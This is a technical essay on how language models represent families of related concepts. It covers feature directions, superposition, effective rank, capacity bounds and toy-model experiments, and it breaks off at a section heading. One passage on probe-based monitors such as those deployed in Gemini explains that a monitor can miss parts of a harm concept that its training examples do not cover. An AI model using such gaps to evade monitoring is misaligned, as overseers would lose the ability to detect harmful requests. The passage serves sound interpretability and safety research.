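# How models represent families of related concepts: directions, categories and superposition

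## What are feature directions, superposition and families of concepts?

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and revises that vector layer by layer before it predicts the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it usually has between several hundred and many thousand dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the text an activation holds, and in what form. They often work on the assumption that each property has its own direction in the space of possible activations, so that one direction represents "this text is in French" and another represents "this text mentions a dog".

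The assumption is easiest to work with when the properties are unrelated. But much of what a model must represent comes in sets, such as months, animals, professions, parts of speech and kinds of harmful request. The members of such a set exclude one another, occur together or fall under a common heading. It is an open question whether a model uses fewer directions than the set has members, one for each member, or more.

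### Features as directions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that takes a text and returns a number. For example, a feature might return 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if not, or it might return how positive the text's sentiment is. The number depends only on the text, so we can list features without looking at any model. The features that matter for a given model are the properties that it represents and that can vary separately.

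The linear model of an activation is then a weighted sum,

h = Σ fᵢwᵢ,

where h is the activation, fᵢ is the value of feature i on this text, and wᵢ is its feature direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is present. A French text about a dog gets w_French plus w_dog, plus whatever else is true of it. Swap the dog for a bridge and the activation loses w_dog, in French or in English. Only this adding-up is linear. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and a model may need many layers to work out that a text is sarcastic before it can add a direction for sarcasm.

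The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations have this form. It grew out of work on word vectors around 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". Even then, the evidence depended on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation but under 30% in a larger one, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The phrase has since become very common, with 447 new papers using it in 2025 by their count, and people mean different things by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings. On the subspace reading, the differences between "man" and "woman" and between "king" and "queen" lie along one line. On the measurement reading, a linear function of the activation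 predicts the concept. On the intervention reading, adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. They showed how a suitable inner product connects these meanings, though only for the last layer.

The hypothesis has a strong version, that every feature is a direction, and a weak version, that some features are. Lee and colleagues think the strong version has failed, partly because several models arrange the days of the week and the months around a circle. They consider the weak version nearly unfalsifiable, since anyone can reply to a counterexample that it was not one of the features the hypothesis covers. The circles are weaker evidence against the strong version than they seem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, so the representation is linear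 again if one treats the subspace's two coordinates as the features. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on what one counts as the features, as Elhage and colleagues conceded in 2022.

A small model trained on moves of the board game Othello gives the clearest example of how much a linear classifier's accuracy can depend on how a feature is defined. Researchers trained linear classifiers to read the piece on each square from the model's activations. The classifiers were 62–75% accurate when the pieces were labeled "black" or "white", but 99% accurate when they were labeled "mine" or "yours". The model represented the board in terms the researchers had not first thought of. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and that seems right for claims about families of concepts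 too.

### Categories, families and three kinds of dependence

A category is one member of a set of related concepts, such as "March" among the months. A family is the whole set, provided that its members' occurrences are statistically dependent. A model can represent categories without giving each one its own feature and direction. For example, it could represent all twelve months with two features, the coordinates of a position in the yearly cycle.

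Dependence comes in three kinds. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a separate rule to build each kind into artificial data, which makes the differences easy to see.

- *Mutual exclusion.* An appointment falls on Monday or on Tuesday. In the artificial data, when several mutually exclusive features would be active at once, the program picks one at random and switches the rest off.
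- *Co-occurrence.* "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, but neither requires the other. The program draws correlated random numbers and activates each feature whose number passes a threshold, so some pairs are active together more often than chance would have it.
- *Parent and child.* Every dog is an animal, and most animals are not dogs. The program sets the child's value to zero whenever the parent is absent.

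One family of concepts can show more than one kind of co-occurrence. A date contains only one month, but in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that a long Wikipedia passage that names January is more likely to name February or December than August. Two experiments on the months may therefore be studying quite different statistics.

The cleanest part of the theory also does not cover families whose members depend on each other. Park and colleagues start from concepts that can be changed independently. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian do not, because one cannot make both switches at once. Park and colleagues argue that concepts that can be changed independently should have perpendicular directions, but this does not determine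 how the directions for Monday and Tuesday should be arranged relative to each other.

### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit in more than m features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and called this superposition. Prieto and colleagues say that a set of features is in superposition when every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition. Two directions overlap when their inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is non-zero, meaning they are not perpendicular. The inner product is positive when the angle between them is less than 90° and negative when it is greater.

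The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of the activation with wᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ,

with the sum running over every feature j other than i. The leading term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of other active features to the readout of this one. Suppose all directions have length 1 and overlap by 0.1. If one other feature is active, feature i reads 0.1 when it should read 0, which is easy to ignore. If ten others are active, it reads 1, which looks exactly like the real thing.

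A feature is sparse if it is absent from most texts. Sparsity matters because little interference builds up when few features are active at a time. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. One feature pushes the activation to +1 and the other to −1. A decoder recovers one feature from the positive part and the other from the negative part, using a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) to discard the wrong sign. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². At p = 1%, that is one text in ten thousand, and the expected squared error over both features is 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other would give an error of 0.01, fifty times as much.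 Above p = 50%, dropping one feature gives the lower error.

If the features in this example exclude each other, they never collide and sharing a dimension causes this decoder no error, so mutual exclusion within a family seems to be a reason for a model to use fewer dimensions. A purely linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature here, at any level of sparsity. A weak linear readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

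Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear readouts to recover all m features approximately. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but this number of dimensions grows with the square of k. They also distinguish the direction a feature adds from the direction used to read it. For example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, but a readout perpendicular to "happy" can still recover "cat" exactly.

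Interference can also help when features tend to occur together. The overlap between their directions can then move the readout toward the correct value, as when "December" in a passage strengthens the readout of "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons (single coordinates of certain activations) respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, but so would other things. For example, if two features are each stored on their own neuron and we rotate their directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes another case, a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers x and y.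 Its neurons respond to mixtures of x and y because mixtures are useful for multiplying, even though the network has enough dimensions to represent x and y separately. Counting the things each neuron responds to is therefore no substitute for finding the feature directions.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly use two tools to find directions. The first, a linear probe, is a small classifier trained on labeled activations. Given texts marked "mentions a dog" or "does not", training finds a vector v and an offset b such that, for an activation h, ⟨v, h⟩ + b is high for the dog texts and low for the others. The vector v is then a candidate direction for reading the concept. High accuracy shows that the information is available in the activation, but not that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.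 Even an accurate probe may also pick up more than the intended concept. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in the training data are mostly about men, a probe for French can come to include maleness.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. An encoder computes a value for each unit, or latent, from the activation. Each latent has its own dictionary direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of those directions weighted by the latents' values, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, usually with a penalty on active latents or a fixed cap on their number. Researchers then label each latent based on the texts that activate it. For example, one latent in Anthropic's Claude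 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its value steers the model's output towards the bridge. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so finding forty latents about months does not by itself show that the model has forty features about months.

### How many directions does a family take?

Two claims sound alike here and are logically independent. "More features than dimensions" concerns a whole activation space. "More directions than categories" concerns one family within it. Imagine a model that packs 10,000 features into 1,000 dimensions and gives each of the twelve months exactly one direction. It has superposition in abundance and nothing extra for the months. Now imagine a model that stores only 300 features in the same space, all perpendicular, and devotes thirty of them to the months. It has no superposition at all and more than twice as many month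 directions as months. Evidence that networks are short of room therefore does not settle how they represent a family. (The two-clause definition does not even require a shortage: a handful of overlapping features in a roomy space can satisfy it.)

There is some support for each possible answer to how many directions a family of concepts uses. Models represent days and months in circles, which suggests fewer directions than categories. Most people picture one direction per category when they speak of "the" direction for a concept. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found that models' representation of "walk" as a verb includes information beyond what "walk" and "verb" each contribute, so a category may take up more than its own direction.

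Whether a concept occupies one direction or several matters to people who use these directions to monitor or change models. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that probes are appealing because the model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no compute compared with running a second model as a monitor. They also found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones. Their best probes are more complex than a single direction, but any probe still depends on its training examples. If a kind of harm occupies several directions and the examples cover only some of them, a monitor can miss the rest. Similarly, an engineer who deletes one direction may leave the concept readable from the others.

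If categories instead share directions, removing one can change the readouts for others. Suppose an engineer removes "Monday" by subtracting from h its component along a unit vector w_Mon. The readout for Tuesday then changes by −⟨w_Mon, h⟩⟨w_Mon, w_Tue⟩, where the first factor is the amount removed and the second is the overlap between the two days' directions. The change is zero if those directions are perpendicular. But if the seven days lie around a circle in a plane, at most two of the other six can be perpendicular to Monday. If they are evenly spaced, none is, so removing Monday changes the readout for every other day.

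## How should the directions of a family be counted?

The simplest way to find a family of K categories in a model is to average the activations for each category over many texts, then subtract the average of these K class means from each of them. This centring removes whatever the categories have in common, such as the fact that a text mentions a month. The centred means add up to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most K−1 dimensions. Two categories span at most a line, three at most a plane, and the twelve months at most eleven dimensions.

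The natural baseline is therefore K−1, not K. If we also include texts that mention no month, there are thirteen groups and the limit is twelve. The class means can span fewer dimensions than this limit, as they do when the months lie around a circle, but never more. "More directions than categories" must therefore refer to something class means cannot show, and it can be read in three ways.

### Extra dimensions, extra features and redundant copies

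A family has *extra dimensions* if information about the category spans more than K−1 dimensions. The additional information must be something that averaging removes, such as a difference between categories that changes with context.

A family has *extra features* if the model represents more separately varying features than there are categories, whether or not they take up more dimensions. For example, a model might tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart using five features: whether a word takes a plural, names an action, has a tense, describes a quality, and can be compared. These features usually occur in combinations typical of one category, but a word like "running" can mix features from several. All five directions could lie in the plane through the three class means, in which case the family would have five features and no extra dimensions.

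A family has *redundant copies* if a probe can read the same category information from several separate directions. For example, two coordinates might each equal +1 for a verb and −1 for a noun, plus independent noise. The class means, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), span one dimension, which is K−1 for two categories, and there is only one feature. But either coordinate is enough to read it, so deleting one leaves the other copy intact, while deleting the direction (1, 1) removes both. Without the noise, it would be odd to call these copies, because the model would simply be adding one vector that overlaps with both axes.

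### Three categories in four contexts

Extra dimensions are easiest to see in a small example. Take three kinds of harmful request (fraud, hacking and weapons) and four contexts: a plain question, a story, a poem and a question in French. Averaging the activations separately for each combination gives twelve cell means, which span at most eleven dimensions after centring. We can split each of them into four parts, as Houghton and colleagues do for words in grammatical classes:

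M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the average of all twelve, α(i) is what harm i contributes in every context, β(c) is what context c contributes for every harm, and γ(i, c) is the interaction component, which is specific to harm i in context c.

| Part | Constraint | Most dimensions it can span |
|---|---|---|
| Category, α | The three vectors sum to zero | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Context, β | The four vectors sum to zero | 4 − 1 = 3 |
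| Interaction, γ | The vectors sum to zero over harms in each context, and over contexts for each harm | (3 − 1)(4 − 1) = 6 |
| Total | | 11 |

The number is six because, in a three-by-four table whose rows and columns all sum to zero, the six entries of a two-by-three block can be chosen freely and determine the rest.

Information about the three harm categories can occupy eight dimensions, counting those of both α and γ. Within any one context, the three categories span a plane, so if the planes for the four contexts are linearly independent, they take up four times two dimensions. Class means would show only the two dimensions of α, because γ averages to zero over contexts. A probe trained only on plain questions would find a direction in the plane for plain questions, which may work badly for poems.

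With C contexts the limit is C(K−1), so it depends on how finely the researcher divides the contexts. Houghton and colleagues built an artificial language with 60 words in four classes, where the interaction could span up to 59 × 3 = 177 dimensions. The class effect adds three more, so information about the four classes could in principle have occupied 180 dimensions. These limits don't measure how much of that space a trained model fills.

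It is also debatable whether all eight dimensions hold category information in a useful sense. Take two categories, X and Y, in two contexts. In context 1, X is at (1, 1) and Y is at (−1, −1). In context 2, X is at (1, −1) and Y is at (−1, 1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the horizontal axis is the shared category direction and the vertical axis holds only the interaction between category and context. A probe that uses only the vertical axis is perfect when trained and tested in context 1, but does no better than chance when we pool the contexts, since a high value means X in one and Y in the other. A later layer could still use the vertical axis if it can get the context from elsewhere in the activation. I would count such dimensions as category information, but anyone who makes a claim about them should state whether reading the category from them requires knowing the context.

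### Effective rank

Rank, the number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans, is a poor count for measured data because averages over finite samples contain noise. Twelve measured cell means, once centred, will almost always span eleven dimensions, even if the model uses two. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* proposes a count that need not be a whole number and gives weak dimensions less weight than strong ones. It uses the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the centred means, which measure how far the points spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives proportions pᵢ, as *OpticalRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, sets out. The effective rank is then exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the proportions. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r.

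Many researchers prefer the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the squared singular values. It also equals n when n of the values are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if one of those n values shrinks, the ratio falls to between n−1 and n. The ratio never exceeds the true rank or, according to *BenchScope* (2026), the entropy-based count for the same λᵢ.

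The count depends heavily on the formula, even when every calculation is correct. Suppose the twelve month means form a circle with weak spread in other directions, so that two singular values are 1 and nine are 0.1. The rank is 11. The effective rank is 5.9, or 2.5 if we compute the entropy from squared singular values. The participation ratio is 2.2.

The estimated effective rank also depends on sample size. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) derives the bias in this estimate, which is usually downward and shrinks in proportion to one over the number of samples. The size of the bias also depends on the whole set of eigenvalues, so two families with the same true effective rank can need different corrections. Comparing a common family with a rare one is a mistake unless both are estimated from the same number of examples.

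### Why the number of dimensions is not the number of features

Even a perfect measurement of dimension would not tell us how many features there are, because any number of vectors fits in a plane. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis:

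- rock (½, √3/2, 0), paper (½, −√3/2, 0), scissors (−1, 0, 0)
- heads (0, 0, 1), tails (0, 0, −1)

The feature vectors wᵢ form the columns of a matrix W. The frame operator is F = WWᵀ, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the sum of the features' squared inner products with u. Along the coin axis, heads and tails contribute 1 each, so the total is 2. Along any direction in the plane of the triangle, the total is 3/2. F therefore has the eigenvalue 2 once and the eigenvalue 3/2 twice. F doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed, unlike WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between features.

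The same overlaps show how much of a dimension each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. Rock has length 1 and overlaps by −½ with paper and with scissors, so its value is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Heads has an overlap of −1 with tails, so its value is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The five values add up to 3, the number of dimensions. In general, as Shi and colleagues note, the sum can't exceed the rank of W. Twelve months evenly spaced around a circle would get 1/6 of a dimension each, and twelve months arranged so that every pair is equally far apart would get 11/12 each.

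All of this assumes that we already know the feature directions, which F alone does not determine. In the plane, three unit vectors at 120° give the eigenvalue 3/2 twice, but so do two perpendicular vectors of length 1.22 and six evenly spaced vectors of length 0.71. We therefore can't tell from F alone whether the plane holds two, three or six features.

Ivanov and colleagues prove much more for the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Their main theorem assumes that the model uses all its capacity, meaning that the Dᵢ add up to the number of dimensions. Each feature has a leverage, which Dᵢ cannot exceed, and the leverages always add up to the rank of W. If the Dᵢ reach the same total, each must equal its feature's leverage, which happens only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Each feature then lies within one eigenspace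 (the set of directions that share an eigenvalue), and the features in each eigenspace spread evenly over it. In the example, the eigenspaces are the plane of the triangle and the coin axis.

They trained 3,200 toy models, each with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions, and found that the sum of the Dᵢ came close to the number of dimensions throughout. This is less impressive for narrow models than for wide ones because, by my calculation, 1,024 random unit directions would reach about 99% of the limit in 16 dimensions but only about two-thirds of it in 512. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, report that the total interference among random directions is within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, so closeness to the minimum is no evidence that training arranged the features well. All 40 matrices that they took from published sparse autoencoders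 and model weights were further from the minimum than the same number of random directions in the same dimension.

For language models, the spectral theory serves only as a diagnostic. Given any weight matrix, one can compute the share of each column's squared length that lies in each eigenspace of F, which shows whether the column is concentrated in one eigenspace or spread across several. But the theorem applies only under the capacity assumption, which Ivanov and colleagues verified only in toy models. Eigenspaces also need not match families. If a model stored a second triangle in a plane perpendicular to the first, both planes would have eigenvalue 3/2 and would together form one four-dimensional eigenspace of F.

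To count features we need a further assumption, such as sparsity. If only one of rock, paper and scissors is ever active at a time, with varying strength, the activations lie on three rays from the origin and we can count the rays. If all three are usually active in varying amounts, the activations fill the plane, and two perpendicular directions reconstruct them as well as the three feature directions do. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to identify the features. Shi and colleagues treat reading a feature along a known direction and finding that direction as separate problems, and the second always needs assumptions about how the activations arise.

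The alternative is to look for inputs on which one proposed feature changes while the others stay fixed. This test works poorly for mutually exclusive categories. If a date is changed so that it is no longer in March, it must be in another month, so "the model has twelve month features" is partly a convention for describing eleven or fewer degrees of freedom. The test works better for proposed extra features, such as whether a word takes a plural, which can differ between words with the same part of speech.

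### Is there room for extra directions?

A model might still lack the capacity for extra directions. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity. The relevant one here is the number of features a layer can hold while linear readouts still recover them.

Let d be the number of dimensions, m the number of features, and k the largest number of features active in any one text (this k is unrelated to the number of categories, K). In this notation, the number of dimensions that Garg and colleagues showed to be sufficient is d = O(k² log m), for feature values between −1 and 1 and linear readouts that must come within ε of them on every such text. They also prove that one cannot do much better, because

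d = Ω((k² / log k) log(m/k)) is necessary.

O means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times", where the constants depend on ε. The lower bound also requires k to be small compared with m.

The proof of sufficiency uses random directions. Once d is about (4/μ²) log m, there are m unit directions whose pairwise overlaps are all below μ. With k features active, the interference is below kμ, so choosing μ = ε/k keeps it below ε. Substituting this value of μ gives a d of about (4k²/ε²) log m, which grows as k² log m for fixed ε.

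The lower bound is harder to prove, because a feature's readout may point in a different direction from the one the feature adds. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m table of inner products between readouts and feature directions. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A table with a large diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere has high rank, so if d is too small, every sizeable subset of the features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. It follows from a result in graph theory that at least 2k features interfere this much with a single readout. At least k of them shift the readout's value in the same direction, so a text that activates those k produces an error above ε. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the readout does not avoid this.

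For a million features, ten active at once and ε = 0.5, the random construction needs about 22,000 dimensions, more than most language models have. That figure covers the worst possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead requires readouts to succeed with high probability for a given set of active features when the directions are random. Without noise, d = (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ) dimensions are then enough for a failure probability of δ. With the same numbers and δ = 1%, that is about 1,500 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) has a matching result for a fixed width, where the number of features that fit grows exponentially with d/k.

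Suppose the model has ten features for every one it had before. If still only ten are active at once, Vompa's formula gives about 1,700 dimensions instead of 1,500. If all ten replacements are active whenever the original was, k rises to 100 and the formula gives about 17,000. Extra features for particular combinations, such as hacking requests in poems, require few additional dimensions because few of them apply to any one text, but splitting a category into many features that are always active together requires many more.

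Extra directions could use more capacity than this for two reasons. Vompa assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features are active together, but within a family they may well be related. A model also has to compute its features before it can store them, and a feature for hacking requests in poems is a logical AND of two others. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of such ANDs. The number of ANDs such a network can handle grows only roughly with the square of its width. That is far slower than exponential growth, but for a width of 4,096 it still allows on the order of a million, ignoring constants. Raw capacity will therefore seldom prevent a model from giving a family of twelve categories a few dozen extra directions. If a model does without them, the more likely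 explanation is what its training data and objective reward.

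## How does correlation change the way features are arranged?

Researchers can study what training data rewards by building small networks and choosing the features' statistics themselves. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues take a list of feature values x, compress it into fewer dimensions as h = Wx, and reconstruct it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b holds one bias for each feature and the columns of W are again the feature directions. Because the decoder reuses W, the network reads each feature along the same direction that the feature adds. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction.

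### Features that occur together

Most of the 2022 experiments used independent features, but a few used pairs of features that were always present or absent together, though each feature had its own strength. When a model represented two of these pairs in two dimensions, the features within each pair were perpendicular. Any overlap between them would cause an error every time the pair appeared, and the ReLU could not remove the error because both outputs should be positive.

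With three pairs in two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. Six independent features do not form a hexagon like this. If both members of one pair have the value 1 and all directions have length 1, the output for each member before the ReLU is 1 + ½ = 1.5, because directions 60° apart overlap by ½. The output for the next feature on either side is ½ − ½ = 0, and the output for the remaining two is −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Shortening every vector to a squared length of ⅔ brings the 1.5 down to exactly 1, so the overlap between partners supplies part of the correct value. In the experiment, the strengths varied independently, so the reconstruction was only approximate.

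When the pairs appeared more often, partners merged. The network then stored (a + b)/√2, the principal component of the pair, and dropped (a − b)/√2, so it recorded that the pair was present but not which member was stronger. No pair merged when each pair was present in up to about 5% of inputs, one merged between 5% and 15%, and all three merged above about 25%. Two correlated features can therefore take two perpendicular directions, two overlapping ones or a single shared one, depending on how much room the network has and how often the features occur.

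The tendency towards perpendicular directions also appeared in a larger model with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, although the model as a whole was in superposition. A researcher who examined only one set would see no sign that ten other features use the same space.

### Features that exclude each other

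Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions, so two of them shared one dimension and the ReLU removed the negative readout.

Three exclusive features can share a plane in the same way. In the triangle of rock, paper and scissors, where each pair overlaps by −½, the readouts without a bias are:

| Active features (value 1 each) | Rock, paper, scissors before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
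|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rock and paper | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reconstruction is exact when only one feature is active, whatever its strength. When two are active, each is reconstructed at half its true value. When all three are equally active, the activation is zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one.

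The same argument works for K exclusive features arranged as a simplex, where every pair overlaps by −1/(K−1). The simplex takes K−1 dimensions, the most that the class means can span. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a plane is enough for any K. For example, twelve months evenly spaced around a circle overlap with their neighbours by 87% of their squared length. If each vector has a squared length of 7.5 and each readout has a bias of −6.5, the readout is 1 for the active month and 0 for its neighbours. This requires much larger weights, with a total squared length of about 90, compared with 12 for a simplex of unit vectors. It also tolerates little noise or variation in feature strength.

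Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion may matter more for superposition than sparsity does. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. Each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise, independently of the other group. The network gave each group its own five-dimensional subspace, far smaller than the 19 dimensions a simplex would need, and the two subspaces were perpendicular. This arrangement left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Features within a group can overlap with little interference because they are never active together, but features from different groups often are.

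They then looked for such subspaces in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Their method rotates the activation space and divides its coordinates into blocks, choosing the rotation that brings each activation closest to its nearest neighbour within each block. If a block holds a single group of exclusive features, its activations lie along a few lines and have close neighbours, whereas they spread out if the block mixes two groups. The method recovered the planted groups almost perfectly in toy models.

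GPT-2 has no planted groups to compare with, so Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in a prompt, such as the previous token, and copied the resulting activation into the original run one subspace at a time. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was, with 0 meaning an even spread across subspaces and values near 1 meaning that a single subspace accounts for nearly all of it. The coefficient averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.21 for random ones and 0.56 for the best alternative method. This is decent evidence that GPT-2 stores different variables in different subspaces, but it does not show that each subspace holds exclusive features, or how those features overlap inside it.

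Transformers trained on artificial sequences separate variables even more clearly. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated tokens from five hidden processes running in parallel. Predicting each process required tracking a two-dimensional state. Representing every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers put 95% of the variance of their activations in about ten dimensions, arranged as perpendicular subspaces, even when 480 were available. In terms of the cell-mean table above, they kept each process's own contribution and left out the interactions, which could have filled another 232 dimensions. When the processes depended on each other in ways that made this compact form inaccurate, the models still learned it first and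 added dimensions later in training.

Exclusion explains why months might share a subspace, but not why they should appear there in calendar order. If the months only excluded one another, any order around a circle would work equally well. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where the shared space reflects a relationship such as the order of the days. To explain the order of the months, we need statistics that differ between pairs of months.

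### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues obtained such statistics from real text. Their Bag-of-Words Superposition setting uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each input records only which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder of the 2022 design compresses these yes-or-no values and reconstructs them. The features are known in advance, as in the toy models, but their correlations come from about 1.6 million passages.

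They call features in superposition *linear* if a linear decoder can recover them to within the chosen tolerance, and *non-linear* if only a non-linear decoder can, as with two opposite features that share one dimension.

Correlation makes linear recovery possible because it reduces the number of ways in which the features vary. Let d be the number of features and m the number of dimensions, the reverse of their roles in the capacity bounds above. If we drop the ReLU and measure each feature from its average, the best choice of WᵀW is the projector P onto the m principal components that carry the most variance. Now suppose that the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less. Every input then already lies in the space that P projects onto, so P leaves it unchanged:

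fᵢ = Pᵢᵢfᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼfⱼ.

The first term on the right is the signal, so the interference must equal (1 − Pᵢᵢ)fᵢ, which has the same sign as the signal and makes up the rest of fᵢ. Two words that always appear together can share one direction, each with a squared length of ½, so half of each word's readout comes from its own presence and half from its partner's. In an idealised case where the twelve month values always trace a single cosine wave, the covariance has rank 2 and Pᵢᵢ = 1/6, so one-sixth of a month's readout comes from that month and five-sixths from the other eleven.

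Real text is only approximately low-rank, so the variance outside the top m components causes errors. Some of these are false positives on absent words, which a ReLU with a negative bias can suppress. A single network can therefore use correlation to strengthen a readout and still filter out the remaining interference.

### Why weight decay favours shared directions

The two ways of handling interference need different amounts of weight. If a network filters out all interference, feature i must supply its whole readout through ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, so ‖wᵢ‖² has to be about 1. Adding this up over d features gives ‖W‖² ≈ d, where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights. If the network projects instead, then

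‖W‖² = tr(WᵀW) = tr(P) = m,

because a projector onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, filtering costs about 10,000 and projection costs 1,000. Weight decay, a standard training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours projection, and the advantage grows as m shrinks. A tight bottleneck also makes filtering harder. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the squared overlaps of d unit vectors in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, which is 9 per word at m = 1,000 and 49 per word at m = 200.

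This argument compares only weights, but projection also discards all the variance beyond the first m components, so it is better than filtering only when that loss is small enough. The estimate ‖W‖² ≈ d also assumes that filtering represents every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that narrow toy models trained on independent features represent only some of them and shrink the other directions to nearly zero. The width needed to represent all n features grows in proportion to Ē log(n/Ē), where Ē is the average number active at once.

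Correlated words that don't fit in the model can still cluster by subject. In the Wikipedia models, Prieto and colleagues found such clusters even among words with an R² below 0.3 (less than 30% of their variance recovered). At m = 200, the words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the model could not reliably recover whether each word was present. Clustering by category is therefore weak evidence that a model stores each concept in the cluster.

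Weight decay had the predicted effect. Clusters of related words were distinct at m = 200, weaker at m = 800, and distinct again at m = 800 with weight decay. Image classifiers show a related effect without a built-in bottleneck. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers to sort images into ten classes. As they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a 384-dimensional layer fell from 29 to 6, fewer than the nine dimensions that ten class means can span.

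### From a circle to opposite pairs

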